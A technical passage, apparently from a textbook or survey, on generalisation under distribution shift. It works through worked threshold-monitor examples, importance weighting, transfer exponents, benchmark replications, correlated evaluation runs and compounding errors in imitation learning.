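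Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in experiments with three collections of digit images whose digit proportions differ. They trained networks on one collection while aligning the features with those of another, the target. In four tasks, accuracy on the target collection rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising.

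### A test on 12,000 networks

A correct bound can still be a poor guide to which models will do well. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) tested this on DomainBed, a benchmark of images from several sources. Each source is called a domain, such as digits rotated by a particular angle, and a classifier trains on some domains and is tested on another it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed and found that plain ERM did as well as or better than eight specialised methods when all were tuned and tested under the same conditions.

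The team trained about 12,000 image classifiers with ERM on three of the datasets. For each choice of training domains, they drew 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They estimated the three terms of the Ben-David bound from each classifier's internal features and compared them with its actual error on the unseen domain.

The bounds were loose, mostly because the divergence was large. The term $\lambda$ was small, so a single rule using these features could have predicted well in both domains. The team also used a rank correlation to measure how well different quantities ranked the networks by their error on the unseen domain. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

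| Quantity | Rank correlation with error on the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| Full bound, including $\lambda$ | 0.22 to 0.51 |
| Bound without $\lambda$ | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Error on held-out images from the training domains | 0.71 |
| Uncertainty of the network's predictions on the unseen domain | 0.73 |

The ranges cover three versions of the divergence. Without labels from the unseen domain, one can use only the bound without $\lambda$, which is the training-domain error plus the divergence. This sum ranked the networks far less accurately than the training-domain error alone. The last row is the entropy of the network's outputs, which needs no labels but has no comparable theory behind it. Its small advantage over the training-domain error came from the rotated digits, and the training-domain error did better on the other two datasets.

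Vedantam and colleagues use an example to explain how error can be low even when the divergence is large. In a version for monitors, each state consists of pressure and outside temperature, and only pressure matters for safety. If all training data come from summer and all deployment data from winter, a linear rule based on temperature separates the two seasons perfectly, so the divergence between them is as large as it can be. But a monitor that has learned to use only pressure is equally accurate in both.

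The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and Vedantam and colleagues accept that their results do not violate it. Defenders of the theory can argue that it was never meant to rank models, and the threshold monitor shows why it ranks them poorly. Thresholds of 0.79 and 0.81 have the same training error and the same divergence, but their deployment errors are 0.6% and 25%. The bound is 49% for both because it has to cover the worse case. Telling the two apart requires knowing on which states each monitor errs, which cannot be determined from the training error and the divergence.

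The reply successfully defends the theorem, but not its use for choosing between trained networks. The theorem is still influential. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) bases a training method on it and describes the looseness that Vedantam and colleagues found as only a potential risk in certain scenarios. Zhao's 2026 monograph presents the theorem as the "cleanest mathematical entry point" to the subject.

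## When more training data closes the gap under mismatch

A larger sample can lead ERM to a monitor that performs better on the training distribution. That monitor will also perform better in deployment only if the training distribution covers the states that occur there and the hypothesis class contains a rule that classifies them correctly.

### Full coverage and a correct rule

Take again uniform training states and the deployment distribution with half its states between 0.8 and 0.82 and the other half below 0.8. As before, ERM sets the threshold $\hat{t}$ at the lowest unsafe state in the sample. The deployment error is then 25 times $\hat{t} - 0.8$, up to a maximum of 50%, and its average over samples is

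$$\mathbb{E}[R_Q(\hat{t})] = 25\int_0^{0.02}(1-s)^n\,ds = 25\cdot\frac{1 - 0.98^{\,n+1}}{n+1}.$$

| Sample size | Expected population risk | Expected deployment risk | Expected shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 45% | 37 |
| 99 | 1.0% | 22% | 21 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.24 |

More data closes the gap here, but slowly. Reaching an expected error of 1% takes 99 training states under $P$ and 2,499 under $Q$. If the labelled states came from deployment, 99 would be enough, so each would replace about 25 training states.

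The Ben-David bound from the previous section never falls below 48% in this example, because it includes half the divergence, which is 0.48 at every sample size. The bound has to hold for every threshold in the class, but with more data ERM returns thresholds closer to the boundary, where the difference between $P$ and $Q$ has little effect.

### A blind spot in the training data

Now suppose the sampler never visits states between 0.75 and 0.85, perhaps because nobody was willing to hold the boiler that close to its limit, and the training states are uniform over the rest of the range. The lowest unsafe state in the sample can no longer be below 0.85, so the monitor misses every deployment state between 0.8 and 0.82, however large the sample is. Those are half of all deployment states and all of the unsafe ones. As the sample grows, the monitor's error on held-out states from the training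 distribution still falls towards zero.

Other tie-breaking rules give different results. With a large sample, a threshold just above the highest observed safe state is close to 0.75, which catches every unsafe state but raises false alarms on 3% of deployment states. A threshold halfway across the unvisited range is close to 0.8, which happens to be the true boundary. The data don't support either rule over the earlier one, because a true boundary of 0.84 would produce the same training sample.

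If even one training state in 1,000 falls in the blind spot between 0.75 and 0.85, more data closes the gap again. The expected deployment error is then about $2{,}500/n$ for large $n$, so reaching 1% takes about 250,000 states. At 10,000 states the error is still 22%, and an engineer watching the learning curve could easily mistake slow progress for none.

### No correct rule in the class

More data can fail to help even when the training distribution covers every pressure seen in deployment. Suppose that pressures between 0.4 and 0.41 are also unsafe, for example because they make a pipe resonate. In deployment, 50% of states are below 0.4, 30% are in the resonance band, 5% are between the band and 0.8, and 15% are above 0.8. The training distribution is uniform over the whole range.

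No single threshold classifies all of these states correctly. In a training sample of 1,000, a threshold near 0.8 misses about 10 states in the band. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch those 10 but add about 390 false alarms. ERM therefore keeps the threshold near 0.8, and a larger sample only makes it do so more reliably. At that threshold, the population risk is 1% but the deployment risk is 30%, compared with 5% at a threshold of 0.4.

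More data closes the gap if the class is enlarged to contain the correct rule, which here means letting each rule flag one interval as well as everything above a threshold. This raises the VC dimension from 1 to 3, and the sample must be large enough to include states from the band. A sample of 100 states misses the band 37% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 almost never does.

### Reweighting the sample

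Another remedy keeps the thresholds and changes the objective. Importance weighting multiplies each training loss by the density ratio $w(x)$, so ERM minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

As in the previous section, these weights turn an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$. In the resonance example, each state in the band has a weight of 30, and each state between the band and 0.8 has a weight of 0.128, so the 10 missed states now count as 300 and the 390 false alarms as 50. Weighted ERM therefore moves the threshold to 0.4 and reaches 5%, the best any threshold can do.

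The price is extra noise. Suppose each loss carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An ordinary average of $n$ losses has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The weighted average has

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2], \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of unweighted states that would give the same noise. The mean squared ratio is 12.8 in the full-coverage example, so 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 78 unweighted ones. In the resonance example the ratio is 9.7, and 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 103.

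These figures are averages over all states, and the estimate for a particular rule can be less precise. In the full-coverage example, a threshold of 0.81 makes errors only where the weights are 25. Its deployment error is 25%, and estimating that from 1,000 weighted training states gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, the same as estimating it from about 30 deployment states.

Capping the weights reduces the noise but reintroduces some of the mismatch. With a cap of 10 in the resonance example, the missed states count as 100 against 50 for the false alarms, so ERM still chooses 0.4. The effective sample size rises from 103 to about 367. When the mean weight is no longer 1, the formula for this size also needs the square of that mean in the numerator. With a cap of 4, the missed states count as only 40 and ERM returns to 0.8. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas,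 Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound with this trade-off. The bound's sampling terms grow with the largest weight, so the paper suggests capping or smoothing the weights.

Weighting cannot help in a region where the sample contains no states, because there is nothing there to weight. It also requires knowing the density ratio or estimating it from unlabelled deployment states. Loukas and colleagues show that uniform training data are the safest choice when nothing is known about $Q$ except that it is spread widely over a known range. Their theorem assumes that the learner reaches the same zero-one risk on whatever distribution it trains on, so it does not account for sampling error or the learning method's inductive bias.

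Entropy measures the spread of the deployment distribution $Q$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest amount by which the entropy of $Q$ may fall short of the uniform distribution's, and let $r$ be the monitor's risk on uniform states. The deployment risk is then at most $(\gamma + \ln 2)/\ln(1/r)$. In the full-coverage example, $\gamma$ is 1.37, so a uniform risk of 1% guarantees a deployment risk of at most 45%. Reducing the uniform risk to 0.01% lowers this bound only to 22%. Guaranteeing a given deployment risk for every such $Q$ requires a much lower uniform risk than guaranteeing it for one known $Q$.

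### Why weights can stop mattering for large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that importance weights had little effect on deep networks trained long enough to separate their training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain why in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. With zero-one loss, a rule that makes no training errors has a weighted risk of zero under any weights. Networks train on smoother losses, but the result is similar after enough training.

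Consider a linear rule with exponential loss. Let $r$ be the length of its weight vector and $m_i$ the margin of state $i$, meaning its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. The weighted loss on that state is

$$w_i\,e^{-r m_i} = e^{-(r m_i - \ln w_i)}.$$

A weight of 25 has the same effect as reducing $r m_i$ by 3.2. Once the rule separates the data, gradient descent can always lower the loss by increasing $r$, so $r$ grows without limit and the fixed reduction of 3.2 becomes negligible. The boundary converges to the one with the widest margin between safe and unsafe states, whatever the weights are.

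The remaining difference shrinks very slowly, like one over the logarithm of the number of training steps, so weights can still influence a network when training stops early. They also matter when the rule cannot separate the data, as with thresholds in the resonance example. For nonlinear networks, the result of Xu and colleagues requires further conditions, including a restriction on the architecture that rules out bias terms.

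A network that can fit the resonance band does not need importance weights to find the correct rule, because its class already contains that rule. But it may have too few training states where deployment states are common, and weighting cannot add more.

### How many deployment states a training state is worth

The effective sample size describes how precisely a weighted average estimates a risk. It can badly understate how much a training sample reveals about the best rule. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure the second quantity directly. Let $\mathcal{E}_P(h)$ be the excess risk of a rule $h$ over the best rule in the class under $P$, and define $\mathcal{E}_Q(h)$ in the same way. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\rho$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

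$$\mathcal{E}_Q(h) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)^{1/\rho} \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Up to constants, $n$ training samples are then as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ deployment samples. With $\rho = 1$, the mismatch reduces their usefulness by at most a constant factor, such as the 25 in the full-coverage example. With $\rho = 2$, 10,000 training samples are as useful as 100 deployment samples.

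The exponent is 2 when training states thin out towards the boundary, as they do if operators avoid pressures just above the limit. Suppose deployment states are uniform between 0 and 1, and training states are uniform below 0.8 but have density $10(x - 0.8)$ above it. The strip from 0.8 to $0.8 + s$ then has probability $s$ in deployment but only $5s^2$ in training. A threshold in that strip with population risk $\varepsilon$ has deployment risk $\sqrt{\varepsilon/5}$, so $\rho = 2$. The expected deployment error of ERM is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 4% with 100 training states and 0.4% with 10,000. Training on about 250 deployment states would also give 0.4%, but the rule of thumb gives 100 because it ignores constants.

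In this example the density ratio is unbounded near 0.8 and its mean square is infinite, so the effective sample size for weighting is zero, yet plain ERM still learns the boundary. Hanneke and Kpotufe object to density ratios because they do not depend on the class of rules and may be large where this hardly matters for learning.

The exponent $\rho$ can also be below 1. If training states are concentrated near the boundary so that the strip has probability proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, then $\rho = 1/2$ and 100 training samples are about as useful as 10,000 deployment samples. Sampling more heavily near a suspected boundary can therefore work better than matching the deployment distribution.

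The exponent $\rho$ is infinite with a blind spot, because a threshold of 0.85 has no excess risk in training but an excess risk of 50 percentage points in deployment. It is also infinite for thresholds in the resonance example, where the best training rule has an excess deployment risk of 25 percentage points. More data can fix the examples with a finite exponent, but not these two.

### When deployment labels are worth buying

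If $P$ and $Q$ share a best rule and have equally noisy labels, the best achievable excess risk from $n_P$ training samples and $n_Q$ deployment samples is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\big(n_P^{1/\rho} + n_Q\big)^{-1/(2-\beta)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is 1 when labels have little noise, which gives the fast rate, and 0 in the worst case, which gives the slow rate. With 10,000 training samples and $\rho = 2$, the sum in brackets is $100 + n_Q$. Adding 10 deployment labels therefore changes little, but after adding 1,000 the training sample hardly matters. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that discarding the less informative of the two samples entirely loses only a constant factor, although nobody knows in advance which sample that is.

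Whether to buy deployment or training labels depends on their relative price and on how accurate the monitor has to be. With little label noise, reaching an excess deployment risk of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon$ deployment labels or $d/\varepsilon^{\rho}$ training labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For $\rho = 2$, $d = 1$ and a target of 1%, that means about 100 deployment labels or 10,000 training labels, so deployment labels are the better buy if they cost less than 100 times as much as training labels. For a target of 0.1%, the break-even price ratio rises to 1,000.

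Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure for buying labels without knowing $\rho$. It spends equal amounts on training and deployment labels and doubles the budget in each round. It stops when the deployment labels alone guarantee the target, or when all rules that fit the training labels nearly as well as the best one agree with each other on nearly all of a large set of unlabelled deployment states. The total cost stays within constant and logarithmic factors of the cheaper option. Like the exponent, the procedure relies on one rule being best in both training and deployment. It is impractical for a neural network because it requires searching through all near-optimal rules.

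When $\rho$ is infinite, even a few deployment labels help more than any number of training labels. In the blind-spot example, adding 20 labelled deployment states lowers the expected deployment error from 50% to below 5%.

Getting more training data from additional sources is less dependable. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) considers many sources that share the same best rule but each provide only a fixed number of samples. Pooling all the data is nearly optimal when there is little label noise, but with more noise, no method can guarantee that its error falls as sources are added unless it has further information, such as a ranking of the sources by how close they are to the deployment distribution.

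### Bounds that combine shift and sample size

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, from August 2026, puts both parts of the problem into one bound for ERM. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q(\hat{h}) - \min_{h} R_Q(h) \le \underbrace{L\,W(P,Q)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\min_{h} R_P(h) - \min_{h} R_Q(h)}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\frac{24\,\mathcal{C}}{\sqrt{n}} + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

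Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $\mathcal{C}$ measures the capacity of the class, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The environment term compares the best achievable risks under the two distributions and is negative if deployment is inherently harder. Moving $\min_h R_Q(h)$ to the right-hand side cancels part of this term and shows that the deployment risk is at most the best achievable population risk plus the shift and sampling terms.

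The theorem assumes that the training samples are independent and come from a bounded space, and that the loss is bounded and changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two cases. The last condition excludes the zero-one loss, but logistic loss meets it if the rules' weights are bounded.

Only the sampling term shrinks with $n$. The same paper shows that the shift term can be exact. In its example, the learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and has loss $|1 - xz|$, where $z$ is always 1 in training, so ERM picks $x = 1$. If $z$ is always 3 in deployment, the loss is 2, although $x = 1/3$ would have given zero loss. The learner could not have discovered this from more training data. In other problems, such as the full-coverage example, the shift term is too large because the distance $W$ stays the same even when more data removes the gap, so an upper bound alone cannot prove that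 more data is useless.

For that one needs a lower bound, and Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives one that does not depend on $n$. A system switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime, with fixed probabilities at each step, and is calm at present. If a rule errs on a share $R_0$ of calm states and $R_1$ of crisis states, its shift gap is exactly

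$$(p - \pi)(R_1 - R_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of crisis states in training and $p$ is the probability that the next state is a crisis state. A monitor that errs on 2% of calm states and 30% of crisis states, with $\pi = 5\%$ and $p = 20\%$, has a shift gap of 4.2 points.

The lower bound applies when the training data contains no crisis states. Two problems can then look identical in training but differ in a crisis, and every learner has, on at least one of them, an expected excess risk proportional to $p$ times the divergence between the regimes. The previous section used the same argument for deployment states that training never visits. Once training includes some crisis states, the lower bound no longer applies and the worst-case excess risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{blocks}}}$, where $n_{\text{blocks}}$ is the number of nearly independent stretches of data.

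Poudel also examined ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days with about 96% accuracy. A penalty based on the share of crisis days that actually occurred after training had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the realised gap. Some of that correlation is built in, because both quantities include the mismatch in crisis shares as a factor. When the penalty instead relied on a prediction of future crises from the training period alone, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Crises were too rare in the eight-year training windows to estimate how often they would recur.

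### Replications of image benchmarks

Natural shifts do not come with labels saying whether coverage or the class is at fault. The first difficulty is to establish that a drop in accuracy comes from shift at all. The new test sets that Recht and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019 are the best-known attempt, following a 2018 study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

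The rival explanation was test-set reuse, the source of the adaptivity gap described earlier. If it were right, each further point of accuracy on the old test set should bring less than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues found that each point brought 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This rules out the most harmful form of reuse, but reuse could still have inflated every model's accuracy on the old test set by about the same amount.

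A small increase in difficulty can produce such slopes. In Recht and colleagues' illustrative model, each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and accuracy is $\Phi(\text{skill} - \text{average difficulty})$ in suitable units, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising the average difficulty by 0.45 lowers one network's accuracy from 98.4% to 95.5% and another's from 88.5% to 77.5%. These are the accuracies measured for the best CIFAR-10 network and a much older one. The better network loses less because few images were near the limit of its ability.

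The difficulty of the new test sets depended heavily on how the team filtered candidate images. For ImageNet, they recorded how many paid annotators matched each image to its label, then built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set meant to match the original annotator agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the highest agreement.

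Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the 11.8-point drop to a selection effect created by the replication team's attempt to match the new test set to the original. Agreement measured with only about ten annotators per image is noisy. The new pool contained more unclear images than the original test set, so a new image with 75% measured agreement was more likely than an original one to have a true agreement below 75%. When 40 annotators rated each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained.

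### Larger training sets under natural shift

The replications held the training sets fixed, but later work on images varied them and found that their content mattered more than their size. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) changed the mix of image styles in the training data of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. Robustness changed strongly on drawings and other stylised images but barely on natural photographs, for which the share of relevant training data had stayed the same. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that even a very large initial training set does not ensure robustness after a model is trained further on a narrower task.

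Variety within the training data can help ERM for a related reason. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) describe a regression with one input that causes the outcome and one that only reflects it. Least squares gives the second input less weight as it becomes noisier, so training sources in which that input varies widely lead ERM towards the stable relationship. Their experiments used only synthetic data, and their theory does not account for the number of samples per source.

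The most direct test of sample size is *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, October 2026), which uses eight real tabular tasks, including flight delays, bank fraud and weather. For each task, the paper increases the training set from 10,000 examples to as many as about ten million while keeping two test sets fixed. One has a natural shift, usually because it comes from a later period, and the other is a control set from the training distribution.

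On most tasks, more training data improved accuracy under shift for both neural networks and tree-based models, often up to the largest training sets. At smaller sizes, accuracy on the shifted and control sets mostly improved together. Beyond about a million examples, the two could diverge, depending on the validation data used to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation data came from the training distribution, larger training sets made neural networks more accurate on the control set but less accurate under shift on several tasks, while tree-based models showed smaller gains or a mild decline. When the validation data came from the shifted distribution, accuracy under shift generally held steady or improved.

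Similarly, larger networks helped more on the control sets as the training set grew, but on the shifted sets, increasing network size beyond a moderate level brought little or no consistent benefit. This resembles the resonance example, where more training data made ERM choose the best rule for $P$ more reliably, although Rubachev and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Tabular foundation models are networks that take a whole training set as input and predict without further training, so practitioners usually add the validation examples to that input. Adding shifted validation examples improved the models' accuracy under shift, but on tasks with stronger shifts, accuracy still fell as the rest of the training set grew.

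## How a running system changes the states its classifier sees

Bounds on the sampling gap assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. States from a running system break this assumption in two ways. Consecutive states resemble each other, so a recording contains less information than the same number of independent draws. And if anyone acts on the classifier's output, it influences later states, so the deployment distribution depends on the rule that ERM selects.

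### Correlation within a run

A run is one uninterrupted stretch of operation, such as one drive or one conversation with a language model. Suppose an engineer tests a fixed monitor on $k$ independent runs of $m$ states each. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the loss on one state, and let $c$ be the correlation between the losses on two states from the same run. The average loss over all $km$ states then has variance

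$$\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\big[1 + (m-1)c\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the design effect. It exceeds 1 because each loss has a covariance of $c\sigma^2$ with each of the $m-1$ other losses in its run. Dividing the number of states by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 100 runs of 1,000 states and a within-run correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 500.5, so the 100,000 states carry about as much information about the monitor's error rate as 200 independent ones. If the engineer had kept only ten states from each run, the effective sample size would still be 182. Longer runs cannot raise the effective sample size above $k/c$, which is 200 here, but doubling the number of runs doubles it.

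Even a weak correlation between observations in the same run matters when runs are long. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, calculates that a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per group multiplies standard errors by about 3.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect in language model tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, allowing for correlation raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only about 10%.

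The correlation $c$ depends on the particular rule's losses, and the engineer may not know it. The engineer can instead safely treat each run's average loss as a single draw between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the same error bar as for 100 independent states, 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. Treating all 100,000 states as independent would give 0.4 points, which is far too narrow if the monitor fails throughout some runs and works perfectly in others.

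Tests without any failures need the same caution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers with 95% confidence takes 299 independent prompts, none of which produces a harmful answer. If a monitor fails either throughout a run or not at all, each run counts as only one trial, however many states it contains. At the same confidence level, 100 runs without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

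Longer runs may not help training either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the worst-case error of a rule learned from whole runs falls with the number of runs but not with their length, even if the learner is choosing between only two rules.

### Why to split by run

Suppose the engineer shuffles all 100,000 states and holds back a fifth of them for testing. Almost every test state then has a near-duplicate in the training set, recorded a moment earlier or later. A rule that matches each state to its run and predicts that run's label would do very well on this test and could fail on a new run. The test measures error on new states from old runs, but the engineer wants to estimate the population risk on new runs. Holding back 20 complete runs avoids this problem.

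Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite studies of monitors that detect faulty bearings from their vibrations. Accuracy in these studies fell from near 100% to around 40–60% when the test set contained only bearings that were absent from training. Some of the drop could have come from training on fewer bearings, because whole bearings were held out for testing. To check this, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. Performance still fell, so the overlap between training and test bearings had inflated the earlier results. They also found that the number of different bearings in the training set was decisive for performance on new ones.

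Which unit to hold out for testing depends on what will be new in deployment. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to locate a smartphone in a mine from distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random split overstated performance on new devices by 0.14 and on new people by 0.41. This was partly because the inputs were overlapping time windows, so the same readings appeared in both training and test data.

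*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) recommends care even with chronological splits for attacks on industrial control systems, which last for continuous stretches of time. Windows can straddle the boundary between training and test data, and engineers sometimes use the test data to set the alarm threshold.

### How one error leads to more

Feedback changes $Q$, whereas correlation makes a sample less informative but leaves $P$ and $Q$ unchanged. The theory of feedback is most developed for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's behaviour, for example to steer a car. The learner's rule is a policy, which chooses an action for each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ERM with the expert's actions as labels. Its training distribution $P$ covers the states the expert visits, but in use the policy meets the states its own actions lead to.

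Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert on an average share $\varepsilon$ of the states in the expert's runs, each of which lasts $H$ steps. Let each step cost at most 1, for example because the car is off the road. Two observations bound the expected extra cost:

1. Until its first error, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be. By the union bound, the probability of any error during a run is therefore at most $\varepsilon H$.
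2. After an error the learner may be in states that the expert never visited, where training guarantees nothing. At worst, it loses all $H$ steps.

The expected loss is at most $\varepsilon H \times H = \varepsilon H^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 10 steps per run. If the learner's actions did not affect the states, the expected number of errors would be $\varepsilon H = 0.1$.

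The bound is exact if all errors occur at the first step. The learner then errs in 10% of runs, and each error costs 100 steps. If instead the chance of a first error is $\varepsilon$ at every step, and the learner never recovers, the calculation in Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1),$$

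where the last factor is the number of steps lost if the first error comes at step $t$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$:

| Steps per run | Expected loss if states do not react | Expected loss with equal risk at each step | Worst case, $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a lost learner errs at every step, the third column corresponds to a deployment risk of 4.9% for runs of 100 steps and 37% for runs of 1,000, although the population risk is 0.1% for both. More demonstrations can reduce this shift gap, because a learner that errs less often stays closer to the expert's states. But guaranteeing a loss of at most one step per run requires $\varepsilon \le 1/H^2$, compared with $1/H$ if the learner's errors did not affect which states it sees.

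### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

An obvious remedy is to train on the states the learner will actually meet. These depend on the learner, which does not exist before training, so the procedure has to alternate between training and collecting data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced such a procedure under the name dataset aggregation (DAgger):

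1. Record the expert's runs and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the current policy control the system, and have the expert label each state it reaches with the correct action.
3. Add these states to all earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The guarantee comes from online learning, which studies sequences of decisions. A no-regret algorithm has an average loss that approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all past data has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error of the best single policy on all the states from $N$ rounds. If each of the learner's policies is tested on the states it reached itself, their average error is close to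 $\varepsilon_N$. At least one policy is no worse than this average, so its error on its own states is at most about $\varepsilon_N$.

How much this helps depends on how many steps can be lost to one mistake. Let $u$ be the largest number of extra steps lost to one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error $\varepsilon$ on its own states loses at most $uH\varepsilon$ steps. If the expert can always recover with a loss of five steps, this bound is 0.5 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$. If a wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is $\varepsilon H^2$ again.

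*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, notes that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. The bounds also depend on whether some policy in the class can do well on all the states collected, which may be harder to handle than the states the expert visits. Labelling every state takes a lot of the expert's time, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that constantly switching between the policy's actions and the expert's can make the system oscillate. In a common variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes control only when the system enters an unsafe state and hands it back once the danger has passed.

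In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much compounding errors matter in practice. Their simulated robot learned to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. With 100 demonstrations from an expert that used only recent observations, the policy did best when it carried out four actions before making a new observation. They interpret this as a sign of compounding. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, compounding had only a modest effect.

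They then ran three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections each. This mainly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. It did not stop the policy from repeating the same movements when the expert's actions depended on events too long ago for the policy to observe. As in the resonance example, labels from the right states cannot help if no rule in the class can fit them.

### What no method can avoid

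Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved that the factor $H^2$ is unavoidable in general, and so is not a weakness specific to behaviour cloning. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states and $N$ runs, every method has some problem on which it loses at least a constant times $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ steps. This holds even if the learner can query the expert during those runs, as in DAgger.

In the hard problems, some states are so rare that $N$ runs are likely to miss them. At each step, the learner has a chance of about $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ of reaching such a state. There it can only guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess. By step $t$, it has gone wrong with probability about $|\mathcal{S}|t/N$, and summing this over $H$ steps gives the bound. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so DAgger has no advantage over it in the worst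 case. DAgger can do better only in problems where mistakes are recoverable.

The hard problems also allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so data from one step give no information about another. Foster and colleagues showed that the loss grows only in proportion to $H$ if the expert follows a single deterministic policy throughout and the class contains that policy. The fast-rate bound for the realisable case explains this when applied to whole runs instead of single states. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, any policy that fits the data perfectly departs from the expert in at most 0.99% of runs. If each run has 100 steps, such a policy loses at most 0.99 steps on average. Treating 0.99% as the error rate at each step and multiplying by $H^2$ would give a bound of 99 steps.

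Knowing the system's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, also helps. A driver who has left the road must know what steering does in order to get back. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations and, in other states, chooses actions that keep the overall distribution of states close to the expert's. Its loss is of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible. For $H = 100$, replacing $H^2$ with $H^{3/2}$ reduces the loss by a factor of 10, ignoring constants.

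Errors can be much larger when actions are continuous. The $\varepsilon H^2$ bound requires the learner to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time, but a learned steering angle is nearly always slightly off. If the system and the policy together amplify a deviation by 10% per step, an initial deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

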